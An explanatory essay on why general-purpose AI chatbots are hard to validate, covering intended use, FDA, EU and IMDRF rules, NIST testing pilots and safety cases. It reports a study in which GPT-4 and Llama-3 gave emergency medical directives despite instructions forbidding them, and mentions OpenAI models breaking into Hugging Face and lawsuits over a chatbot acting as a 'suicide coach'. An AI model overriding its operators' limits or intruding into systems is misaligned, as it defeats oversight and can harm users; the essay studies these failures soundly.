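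Another commenter argued that people recognise some harms without a standard, since almost everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed 99% of life on Earth. Manheim answered that anyone who can recognise such a failure already has an informal standard. This seems fair, but counting informal standards makes the requirement far easier to meet. The developer in the self-harm example has met it for one narrow claim by writing down which answers the grader should mark as harmful. Milder harms are also harder to recognise, and human raters can struggle to agree on how to label them.

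Another commenter replied that safety is a property of applications rather than models, except when a model develops goals of its own. There is a lot of truth in this. A model that gives terrible answers about self-harm does no damage inside a program that sorts invoices. But the idea is less helpful to a company that offers one chatbot to everyone, because the application is then to answer whatever people ask. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, cannot control the applications at all. Before release, it can only examine the model and guess how people will use it.

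The best reply to the word "meaningless" is that failed attempts to cause harm are still evidence. The commenter's example was GPT-4, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested for dangerous abilities before its release. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task, and that they would discover the ability 70% of the time if it existed. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to:

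(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

If the search is weak and would find the ability only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 18%. The testers learn something in either case, but they have to name the task and estimate how good their search was, so this reply also depends on a definite idea of failure. The calculation doesn't cover harms that nobody looked for.

### Why does a steel rod not have this problem?

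One commenter objected that engineers know what cars are for, but nobody knows all the purposes of a language model. Manheim replied that a manufacturer doesn't know what people will use a metal rod for either. His example shows that a general-purpose product can still have tested limits. The manufacturer verifies that the rod holds, say, 500 kg, and whoever builds a crane with it checks that 500 kg is enough.

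The arrangement works because a few properties, such as strength and length, predict how a rod will behave in almost any structure. Nobody has found such a short list for language models. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that evaluators should look for one. For example, they could report the largest maze a system solves reliably instead of the share of test mazes it solves. That size, which would be something like a load rating, doesn't depend on how many easy mazes the testers included.

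To produce such a rating, evaluators have to know what makes a task hard for the system, and the tasks that are hard for an AI system may not be the ones that are hard for people. Burden asks what we should make of a chess program that can beat a world champion but loses to an amateur. A load rating would be no use for a rod that held 500 kg one day and broke under a much lighter load the next.

### Why is verification incomplete too?

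Engineers who can't yet validate a device can usually still verify it. For a general-purpose model, verification is also only partial, because no list of requirements covers everything the model might do. Tasks can also combine in arbitrary ways, as in Burden's example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. If requests vary in ten respects, with ten possibilities each, there are ten billion combinations.

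FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for the agency's outside advisers, acknowledges that it would be unreasonable to test every conceivable input. NIST says evaluators cannot turn some requirements into testable criteria.

The ten billion combinations matter less if the developer only wants an average failure rate. The rule of three holds when testers draw requests at random from real use, no matter how many ways the requests vary. But until someone specifies the use, testers have no population to sample, so the missing intended use weakens verification too. Even with a population, a low average failure rate can hide a rare combination on which the model nearly always fails.

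### What if users want opposite things?

Validation works best if users' needs are compatible. But some people who use a chatbot want help hurting others, and a good design should keep them from getting it. Child-resistant caps on medicine bottles pose a similar problem. They have to open for adults but not for small children, so testers try them on both groups and count it as a success when a child can't open one.

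The cap can roughly separate the groups by what their hands can do. A model often has only the words of a request, and people with opposite aims can send the same words. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. 990 are parents, nurses and worried patients, and 10 are thinking of taking an overdose. A plain answer helps the 990 but may endanger the 10. Refusing may protect the 10, if they don't look elsewhere, but it fails everyone else, including any parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets.

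A trial could measure both effects, and could test whether another kind of answer, such as one that gives the safe limit and the numbers for a poison line and a crisis line, is better for everyone. But it can't determine how many parents it is acceptable to leave without an answer to prevent one overdose. Somebody has to decide that before "validated" means anything for this chatbot, and people who read the same trial results could reasonably decide differently.

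### One model in many changing products

When a medical device uses a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other developers adapt, the device maker and the model's developer are usually different companies. The FDA describes how a tool that identifies tumours in biopsy images could share a foundation model with a chatbot that discusses the results. Showing that the tool finds tumours would give us almost no evidence about whether the chatbot explains the results well.

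The model's developer and the device maker also know different things. NIST points out that a developer understands its model but may not know how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know their own requirements but lack the developer's technical knowledge. A device maker can therefore write a sensible validation plan and still be unable to explain the results. FDA's existing guidance on off-the-shelf software leaves the device maker responsible, even though it gives up control over how the software changes.

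FDA has since suggested a partial remedy. HLTH (2026) reports that AI developers could confidentially give the agency information about a foundation model's training, known limitations and healthcare evaluations, which device makers could then refer to in their own applications. This would save a lot of repeated work, but the device maker might never see the information.

Updates also mean that people may use a version of the model that nobody tested. FDA warns that a change in a foundation model's data could alter the intended use of a device built on that model, or bias the device's performance. As of November 2024, the agency had not authorised any device whose model keeps learning after release. FDA does let a manufacturer get advance approval for a bounded set of planned updates, an arrangement that *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*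 compares with European rules on controlled change. This works well when the manufacturer decides what will change and when, but less well when a supplier retrains the model.

OpenAI released four models in its GPT-5 series in about eight months. If a trial that took as long as the one with biology beginners had started on the day the first model was released, its results would have come out at about the same time as the fourth model.

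### How does European law decide what a chatbot is for?

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on that purpose. The Act treats general-purpose models separately, defining them as models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems, so a model needs no stated purpose to fall under the law. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, takes on the duties of a provider.

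This resembles the arrangement for steel rods, where the crane builder has to check that the rod is suitable. But when no company states a purpose, nobody is assigned that check. For example, a patient who asks a general chatbot about a lump is using it for a medical purpose, even though nobody has marketed it for one.

European device law has the same gap. According to *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, any tool that makes a specific medical claim and uses an algorithm to give advice relevant to diagnosis or therapy is a medical device and must go through a strict approval process. The paper states that chatbots on the EU market are probably illegal if they claim to give patients medical advice. General-purpose models don't make such a claim. *Evidence Synthesis* notes that they carry statements that people should not use them for clinical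 decisions, but that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions anyway.

The difficulty remains when a model is given a medical purpose. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* examines models that a provider has fine-tuned, or trained further, for a medical task. EU rules require the provider to define and estimate the device's risks. The paper argues that this approach conflicts with the general capabilities such a model retains.

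### What has FDA done about general-purpose chatbots?

In the United States, a product's intended use is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. FDA can infer that intent from what they say, how the product is designed or how they distribute it, so a disclaimer doesn't necessarily settle the question. But the agency admits that generative AI can make it hard to determine the bounds of an intended use. It gives the example of an app that looks up known interactions between a herb and a drug. FDA ordinarily treats such apps as low-risk, but a version with generative AI might also recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice the maker never meant it to give.

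*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep a model within such bounds. Under 2022 FDA guidance, software for clinicians counts as a device if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or advises on a time-critical emergency. The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that the models were not authorised as devices and so must not give such directives. A longer version of the instructions added 48 examples quoted from the guidance.

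Each model then received requests in five medical settings, five times each, giving 25 answers per model for each kind of request. The requests began with preventive care and moved to an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, the user, as an intern who didn't know what to do, pleaded for help. The table shows how often the final answers were device-like.

| Request | GPT-4, short instructions | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short instructions | Llama-3, with examples |
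|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| The intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

GPT-4 broke its instructions in every emergency, even without a plea from an intern. Both models are old and the samples are small, so the differences between the two sets of instructions may mean little. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that better instructions might have worked. Still, the models' behaviour did not match the written limits, which makes it harder to define a chatbot's use by writing it down.

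Breaking the rule was not obviously bad for the patient. The paper describes all the models' suggestions as clinically appropriate, and telling a bystander to call an ambulance and give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, could save a life. But its table of selected recommendations lists "give aspirin" as Llama-3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. Either the table or the judgement that every suggestion was appropriate is wrong.

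FDA's advisers have mostly discussed products with a medical claim. When they met on 6 November 2025 to consider generative AI for mental health, the chair explained that they would not focus on broadly available tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The meeting covered products intended to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition. Law360 reported that, at about the same time, a wave of lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing a version of ChatGPT that had acted as a "suicide coach" to people who killed themselves. These allegations concern a general-purpose chatbot, the kind of product the committee had chosen not to focus on. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited using its products for medical advice.

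A product labeled for health is easier to validate. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosis from symptoms, so the FDA should regulate it as a medical device. If they are right, someone could validate ChatGPT Health for that use. Their argument would not cover ordinary ChatGPT, even when people ask it the same questions.

In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither guidance nor policy. It drew more than 500 comments. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists unclear intended-use boundaries among the risks. The agency had raised the same problem with its advisers nearly two years earlier. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market was using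 generative AI in a regulated way, so the agency has no approved product to use as a precedent.

### Is it possible to validate anything this complicated?

Some scientists doubt that anyone can validate a complex model, even when its purpose is clear. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) wrote about computer models of groundwater, climate and similar systems, which governments were using for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste. They argue that people can confirm these models to some degree but can never verify them or show that they represent reality accurately. By "verify" they mean "prove true", a much higher standard than the device engineers use.

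Their argument starts from the openness of natural systems. A groundwater model, for example, depends on measurements and assumptions about rock that nobody can fully check. It is a fallacy to conclude that the model is right because its predictions match the observations. If Oreskes promises to stay at home if it rains, and we find her at home, it doesn't follow that it is raining. Several different models can also produce the same output, and two mistakes in one model can cancel each other out.

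A model that fits past data may still fail in the future. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that each checked a model's predictions against what later happened, and none of the five models had predicted accurately. Oreskes and colleagues expected their argument to apply to many models in artificial intelligence too.

It makes little sense to ask whether a chatbot is true, because it doesn't describe nature. A safety evaluation is closer to such a description, because it is a simplified version of real use that the developer uses to predict what will happen to users. Its errors can also cancel out, as we saw earlier.

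Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, replied that validating a model means showing that it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use in a stated context, not that it is true. If the context changes, the model has to be validated again, though the earlier result still holds for the earlier context. This definition is close to how device engineers use the word. It also avoids the absurd conclusion that infusion pumps can't be validated, which would follow from ruling out validation for every open system.

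Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. If "valid" means adequate for showing that a waste site complies with the regulations, they ask who has checked that the regulations are adequate. Pulse oximeters show that this is a reasonable worry. It is a reason to examine the requirements, but it doesn't make validation impossible. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, take a position in between. They think engineers can verify a computer model's calculations with high confidence, and that validating the underlying mathematical model is the bottleneck.

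Rykiel's definition keeps validation possible for groundwater models and pumps, but not for a general-purpose AI model. Rykiel requires people to specify the model's purpose, performance criteria and context before validation starts, and the developer of a general-purpose model has not fixed any of these. Oreskes and colleagues' practical advice is easier to apply. They object that "verified" and "validated" suggest a yes-or-no answer and encourage people to claim a positive one, when confirmation is a matter of degree. A developer could follow this advice by stating which claims about a model have strong, weak or no support.

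### Validating one use at a time

Rykiel also describes qualification, a way to extend a validated model to new situations. Testers start with a use for which the model has passed, then test it in others. Each pass widens the range of approved uses, while a failure leaves earlier approvals in place. The developer in the self-harm example might begin with adults who mention self-harm in a first conversation, then try longer conversations, then teenagers, then other languages.

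Validating each named use separately gives the most trustworthy results, because each validation has a definite population and a definite need. But it takes a lot of work. A developer with 20 named uses and a new model every two months would have to do 120 validations a year, or show that some of the old results still apply. And if the 20 uses accounted for 70% of conversations, the other 30% would have no validation.

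FDA is considering a broader unit of validation than the single use. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as weighing a "competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. The comparison is attractive because doctors are general-purpose too. We rely on exams and supervised practice rather than validating a doctor separately for every disease, and we expect the results to carry over to patients the doctor hasn't met.

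A long record supports that expectation for people, but the evidence for models is less encouraging. In the British medical study, the chatbots' exam scores did not predict how well people did with them. A credential for AI would therefore have to rely heavily on something like the supervised practice, which is the slow part. Weissman and colleagues also raise the possibility of a "generalized" authorisation, but note that nobody knows the best way to assess the safety and effectiveness of a system with such a broad purpose. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question the FDA's legal authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

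### Making a claim that holds in every use

A developer can also avoid the question of intended use by making a claim that covers all uses. A model that can't plan a cyberattack won't plan one as a tutor, a travel agent or a hacker's assistant. The commenter who discussed ARC's tests interpreted them as showing that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that wasn't already dangerous. They called this impressive for a new AI model but unimpressive by the standards of other industries, where nobody would congratulate a carmaker because its entertainment system never drives the car off a cliff. Manheim replied that carmakers don't always isolate the entertainment system from the controls as well as we would expect.

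Claims that a model can't do something dangerous are useful because they don't require predicting what customers will do. They do require thorough elicitation, since a user might supply good tools and a large budget. They also have to cover later additions, because a model that can't carry out an attack alone may be able to after someone trains it further or connects it to better software.

Claims that a model is incapable of a harm also cover only a small part of what can go wrong, and developers can make fewer of them as models improve. A developer can't claim that a fluent chatbot is incapable of discouraging a lonely person from seeing a doctor, because the same ability lets it encourage them. For self-harm, as for most everyday harms, the developer has to measure how the chatbot tends to behave with particular people.

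### Restricting the use

The remaining option is to give the model an intended use by preventing other uses. Manheim asks for something like this, saying developers should state where people can safely use a model and tell them not to use it elsewhere. Written terms are the easiest restriction to impose and probably the weakest. OpenAI's policy against medical advice did not stop people from asking for it, and GPT-4 gave directives in emergencies despite instructions not to.

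FDA suggests that technical restrictions, such as controlling a device's inputs and outputs or limiting a foundation model to one topic, could make existing methods of measuring performance usable again. For example, a hospital could give up most of what a model can do by offering it only to its own clinicians, only for summarising notes, with a filter that blocks other uses. Because the use is now so narrow, engineers could follow ordinary device practice, verifying the filter against a written limit and validating the product with the clinicians who use it.

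For the self-harm chatbot, the developer could pass every conversation that mentions self-harm to a trained person. It would then have to validate only the detector and the handover. But the detector would miss people who only hint at self-harm, and some of the people it caught would leave the chat because they had wanted to talk to a machine. The developer would have to count both groups in the trial.

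## Who should validate, and at what point?

Suppose a mental-health charity wants to put a developer's chatbot on its website. The charity knows who visits the site, what they tend to write late at night and when a volunteer should take over. It doesn't know how the developer trained the model or what the next update will change. The developer does, but has never met the charity's visitors.

A hospital laboratory that buys an approved blood test only has to confirm the maker's results locally. The charity could do the same by resending the 1,000 single messages and checking that about 0.8% of the answers are harmful. But the developer never validated that score for long conversations, so even if the charity got the same score, it would learn very little about how often its visitors would get harmful answers. The charity therefore has to do the validation itself, for a product it didn't build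 and can't inspect.

### What can each party find out?

| Party | What it can examine | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model before release, including its internal activity and versions without safeguards | Knowledge of each customer's users, instructions and tools |
| Deployer, the organisation that offers the system to users | The finished system, with its own users and staff | Access to the model's internals, and people who know how to test it |
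| Outside evaluator | Companies' claims, with less reason to favour a pass | Real conversations with users |
| Regulator | Documents and models that companies would not otherwise share | Staff, and early news of failures |

Developers are best placed to test for dangers that don't depend on who deploys the model, such as its skill at hacking. They can run these tests before anyone is exposed to the model, and thousands of deployers benefit from the same work. Deployers can't repeat these tests, but they can test things the developer never sees.

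The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains how the same weakness can cause different errors in different products. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund. The institute advises evaluators to access the system as users do, with the same filters, tools and memory, but in an environment where mistakes can't affect live services. The charity would therefore test the chatbot with its own instructions, its handover to volunteers and any memory of a visitor's earlier conversations.

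Deployers also have to decide what counts as good enough. The institute suggests listing failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, then fixing and retesting until none remain. For everything else, it suggests comparing the system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people doing the same job. A comparison with trained volunteers would suit the charity well, if it has measured how often they give harmful answers. When it retests after a fix, the charity should use new messages as well as the old ones.

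Outside evaluators can check claims that a developer or deployer has an interest in making. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took its current name in February 2025, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report. If the results are worrying, the institute adds manual testing. For the most serious cases, it brings in experts and sometimes runs studies with human participants, which can take several more weeks. The institute said that the science was too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe, and that it did not know how far results from the quick tests could substitute for results from the slower ones.

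Most evaluators reach a system through an API, which lets their software send it messages. They can rerun the developer's test or try new attacks, but they can't read what the charity's visitors wrote, and the charity has good reasons not to hand over those conversations. Outside evaluators can therefore verify a great deal, but they need the deployer's help to validate a system.

### One application, three kinds of test

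In November, NIST (2025) reported on a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), in which it tried combining evidence from different kinds of test. The pilot used three everyday tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. An application that discussed television series without spoiling the plot stood in for one that protects private information. A meal planner stood in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and a travel planner stood in for the risk of confident falsehoods.

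NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- In model testing, it sent a fixed list of prompts.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, either by releasing forbidden content or by withholding permitted content.
- In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal around their own diet.

Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest risk) and published these examples.

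| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because each did a different task. Within each row, though, the results from the fixed prompts differed greatly from those in ordinary use. The travel planner and the television guide looked less risky under the fixed prompts, and the meal planner looked more than twice as risky.

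Some of the difference could come from how NIST built the scores, because the tests with people included questionnaires and extra annotation questions. If we average only the five annotation questions that NIST scored at all three levels, the field-testing scores become 2.13, 2.88 and 2.84, and the direction of each difference stays the same.

The pilot also used very few fixed prompts: three for the television guide, five for the travel planner and eight for the meal planner. Some of the meal planner's prompts were traps, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". A longer and more typical list might have predicted field use much better. The scores also lack measures of uncertainty, which NIST plans to add, so we can't estimate the size of the usual gap from the pilot. But the results are still a reason not to substitute one kind of test for another. In all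 three examples, NIST's overall score equals the worst of the three levels' scores, so a good result at one level could not offset a bad one at another.

Even these simple tasks were sometimes hard to judge. In 111 of the 741 judgements made before calibration, annotators couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. Clinicians will probably find answers about self-harm harder to judge.

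The field testers were also told to imagine that they wanted a meal or a trip, so their use was simulated, as in the British medical study. The charity could borrow the three-level design, but it would need its own visitors for the last level.

### What does the EU require?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to carry out a full assessment of systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) before putting a model on the market. It also agrees to decide how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable and to keep monitoring the model after release.

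At least once a year, the company has to check whether it followed its own safety framework, which is verification. It also has to check whether the framework suits the risks of its models, including how people will use them over the next 12 months. This second check is close to validation, although the company does both checks itself.

METR (2025) turned the code into a template for companies' safety frameworks. The template calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result is sound for the conditions of the test, so faulty tasks or a bad grader would damage it. The self-harm score has little evidence of external validity, because it comes only from single messages. The template also includes safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which most benchmarks lack. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions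 for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for designing, documenting and otherwise carrying out evaluations that may help meet the same three standards.

The code also sets rules for elicitation and outside testing, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has summarised. Testers must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the context in which the company expects people to use the model (*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). Companies must also bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity and its written reasoning (*Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). A company can skip the outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it made reasonable efforts and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The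 second exception could apply often if few evaluators are qualified.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Five days before these powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The code's chairs had recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

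Regulators also depend on companies for information. After OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Chinese news report that covers this, also describes a new complaints channel for organisations that build on a general-purpose model. They can use it if they think the model's developer has failed in its duties, for instance by supplying poor technical documentation. The charity might need that channel, since it can't plan a sensible trial without knowing the model's limits.

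For the charity, the main weakness of the code is its scope. It covers models, not systems, although developers who follow it should consider the software that others will foreseeably build the model into. It also concerns systemic risks, which may well not include bad advice on one charity's website. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed some of these until December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products until August 2028. Since August, a chatbot has had to tell people they are talking to AI. The EU currently asks for much more evidence about the model than about the product the charity's visitors use.

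### What would medical-device regulators expect?

In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of device regulators from several countries, published a draft on AI-enabled devices titled *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. The draft describes a much fuller sequence of checks than the EU code, though it is neither regulation nor guidance.

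The manufacturer tests the model on data separate from its training data, builds it into the device and verifies the device against its requirements. A clinical evaluation then covers the whole device, along with its users and their workflow. When a hospital installs the device, it is verified and validated again there. Running a simple device on the hospital's past cases may be enough, but a complex one may need a trial period under close human supervision.

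The draft also describes silent testing, in which the device processes real cases but clinicians don't see its output. The charity could similarly have the chatbot write replies, without sending them, during conversations between visitors and volunteers. Clinicians could check the unsent replies for harmful answers, with no risk to the visitors. However, as in OpenAI's replays, every reply would respond to a conversation that someone else had led, so the charity would still need a trial in which the chatbot sends its replies.

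If a manufacturer uses another company's general-purpose model, IMDRF expects it to examine the supplier and the model's version history, update schedule and known limitations, and to consider how gaps in that information could affect safety. IMDRF warns in the draft that such models typically haven't been trained on data representative of the intended patients.

This approach is stricter than the EU code mostly because one company is responsible for the finished product. The manufacturer can rely on a supplier's tests and a hospital's data, but it has to show that together they support the intended use. With a general-purpose chatbot, the developer can say it never intended the model for the charity's visitors, and the charity can cite the developer's passing score.

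Requiring all of this for every chatbot would be excessive. A small charity doesn't need a clinical trial for a chatbot that gives its opening hours. IMDRF makes the acceptable level of performance depend on how serious the condition is, whether someone else can catch an error, and how directly the output leads to action. By those criteria, a chatbot that talks to suicidal people without supervision needs strong evidence, whether or not it is legally a medical device.

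### Why does validation continue after release?

A trial covers one version of the system and one group of people, and both will change. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for organisations to keep measuring: to confirm that the system works as expected in real conditions, to notice unforeseen outputs and gradual changes, and to find unexpected consequences of using it in new settings.

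The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, so it is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how common each difficulty is. One difficulty is that developers often don't know how people use their models unless a deployer collects and shares that information. Deployers may have promised their users privacy, and companies have little incentive to publicise failures. Correct labels for real conversations may come late or never. Surveys don't solve this, because people tend to answer them only when they are unhappy.

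Rao and colleagues list "Who is responsible for monitoring?" as an open question. Under IMDRF's draft, the manufacturer of a medical device is legally responsible, though in practice it may depend on hospitals to collect much of the data. The charity and the developer would have to settle this in a contract. Privacy makes monitoring especially difficult for them, since people least want a stranger to read the conversations most worth checking.

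Small deployers also collect evidence slowly. Suppose 200 visitors a month mention self-harm. If clinicians read all of those conversations for a month and found nothing harmful, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the rate of harmful conversations. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 conversations with no harm found, or six weeks of data, and the developer might update the model before then.

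Twenty similar charities could pool 4,000 conversations a month and get an answer within days. But the pooled rate could hide one charity where the chatbot does badly, just as the pooled accuracy of pulse oximeters could hide errors in people with dark skin. IMDRF recommends tracking performance separately for each site and relevant group of patients, and deciding in advance what result will trigger an investigation.

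### How does a safety case join the evidence?

By now the charity has evidence from the developer, its own staff, outside clinicians and monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument that uses such evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have written them for decades. Here is a short one for the charity, with invented results.

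| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When adults mention self-harm to the charity's chatbot, fewer than 1% of the conversations contain an answer that clinicians would judge harmful. |
| Argument | The model rarely gives harmful answers to single messages. The charity's instructions and its handover to volunteers reduce the danger in longer conversations. A trial tests all of these together, and monthly reviews look for later changes. |
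| Verified results | The grader marked 8 of 1,000 answers harmful, the logs are complete and clinicians agree with the grader's labels. In staged conversations, the handover started whenever the written rules required it. |
| Validation evidence | Clinicians read 500 trial conversations with adults who had mentioned self-harm, and found a harmful answer in 1 of them. |
| Stated gaps | Teenagers, other languages, people who only hint at self-harm, visitors who declined to join the trial, effects over several weeks, and future versions of the model |

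The developer's test can't support the claim alone, because it covers only single messages and its upper bound of 1.44% is over the limit. Most of the support comes from the trial, where 1 harmful conversation in 500 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.95%, just under the limit. A second harmful conversation would have raised the bound to 1.25%, and the charity would have had to extend the trial or weaken the claim.

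The charity should respond to these gaps, for example by offering the service only to adults and only in English, and by refusing any new version of the model until it has repeated the relevant tests. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that safety cases should report measurements over time and under realistic working conditions. For the charity, this would mean following some visitors for several weeks, with their consent.

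The monthly reviews also need a rule for when to suspend the chatbot. Suppose clinicians read 100 randomly chosen conversations about self-harm each month, and the charity suspends the chatbot if 2 or more contain a harmful answer. If the true rate is 0.2%, as in the trial, there will be a false alarm in about 1.7% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, the charity has a 96% chance of suspending the chatbot in the first month. But if it rises only to 2%, twice the limit, the chance is about 60%, so the chatbot could stay online for another month or two. The charity can calculate these chances before launch and decide whether to pay clinicians to read more conversations.

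### Can a safety case become paperwork?

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case had missed the main dangers and that writing it had become a box-ticking exercise. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

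The charity could easily do the same. If it has already announced the launch, its staff will look for evidence that supports the claim, and a tidy table can make weak evidence look stronger. Adding reviewers may not help. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, human oversight can exist in name only.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer, and renaming them "risk cases". This seems right, because the charity will rely on some argument that its evidence justifies the launch, whether or not anyone writes it down. If the argument is written down, a critic can point out, for example, that the trial excluded teenagers although a third of the site's visitors are under 18.

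But the critic has to be able to affect the decision. The charity could set the 1% limit and the size of the trial before seeing any results, and ask a clinician from outside the project to argue against the case. That clinician should have the authority to delay the launch.
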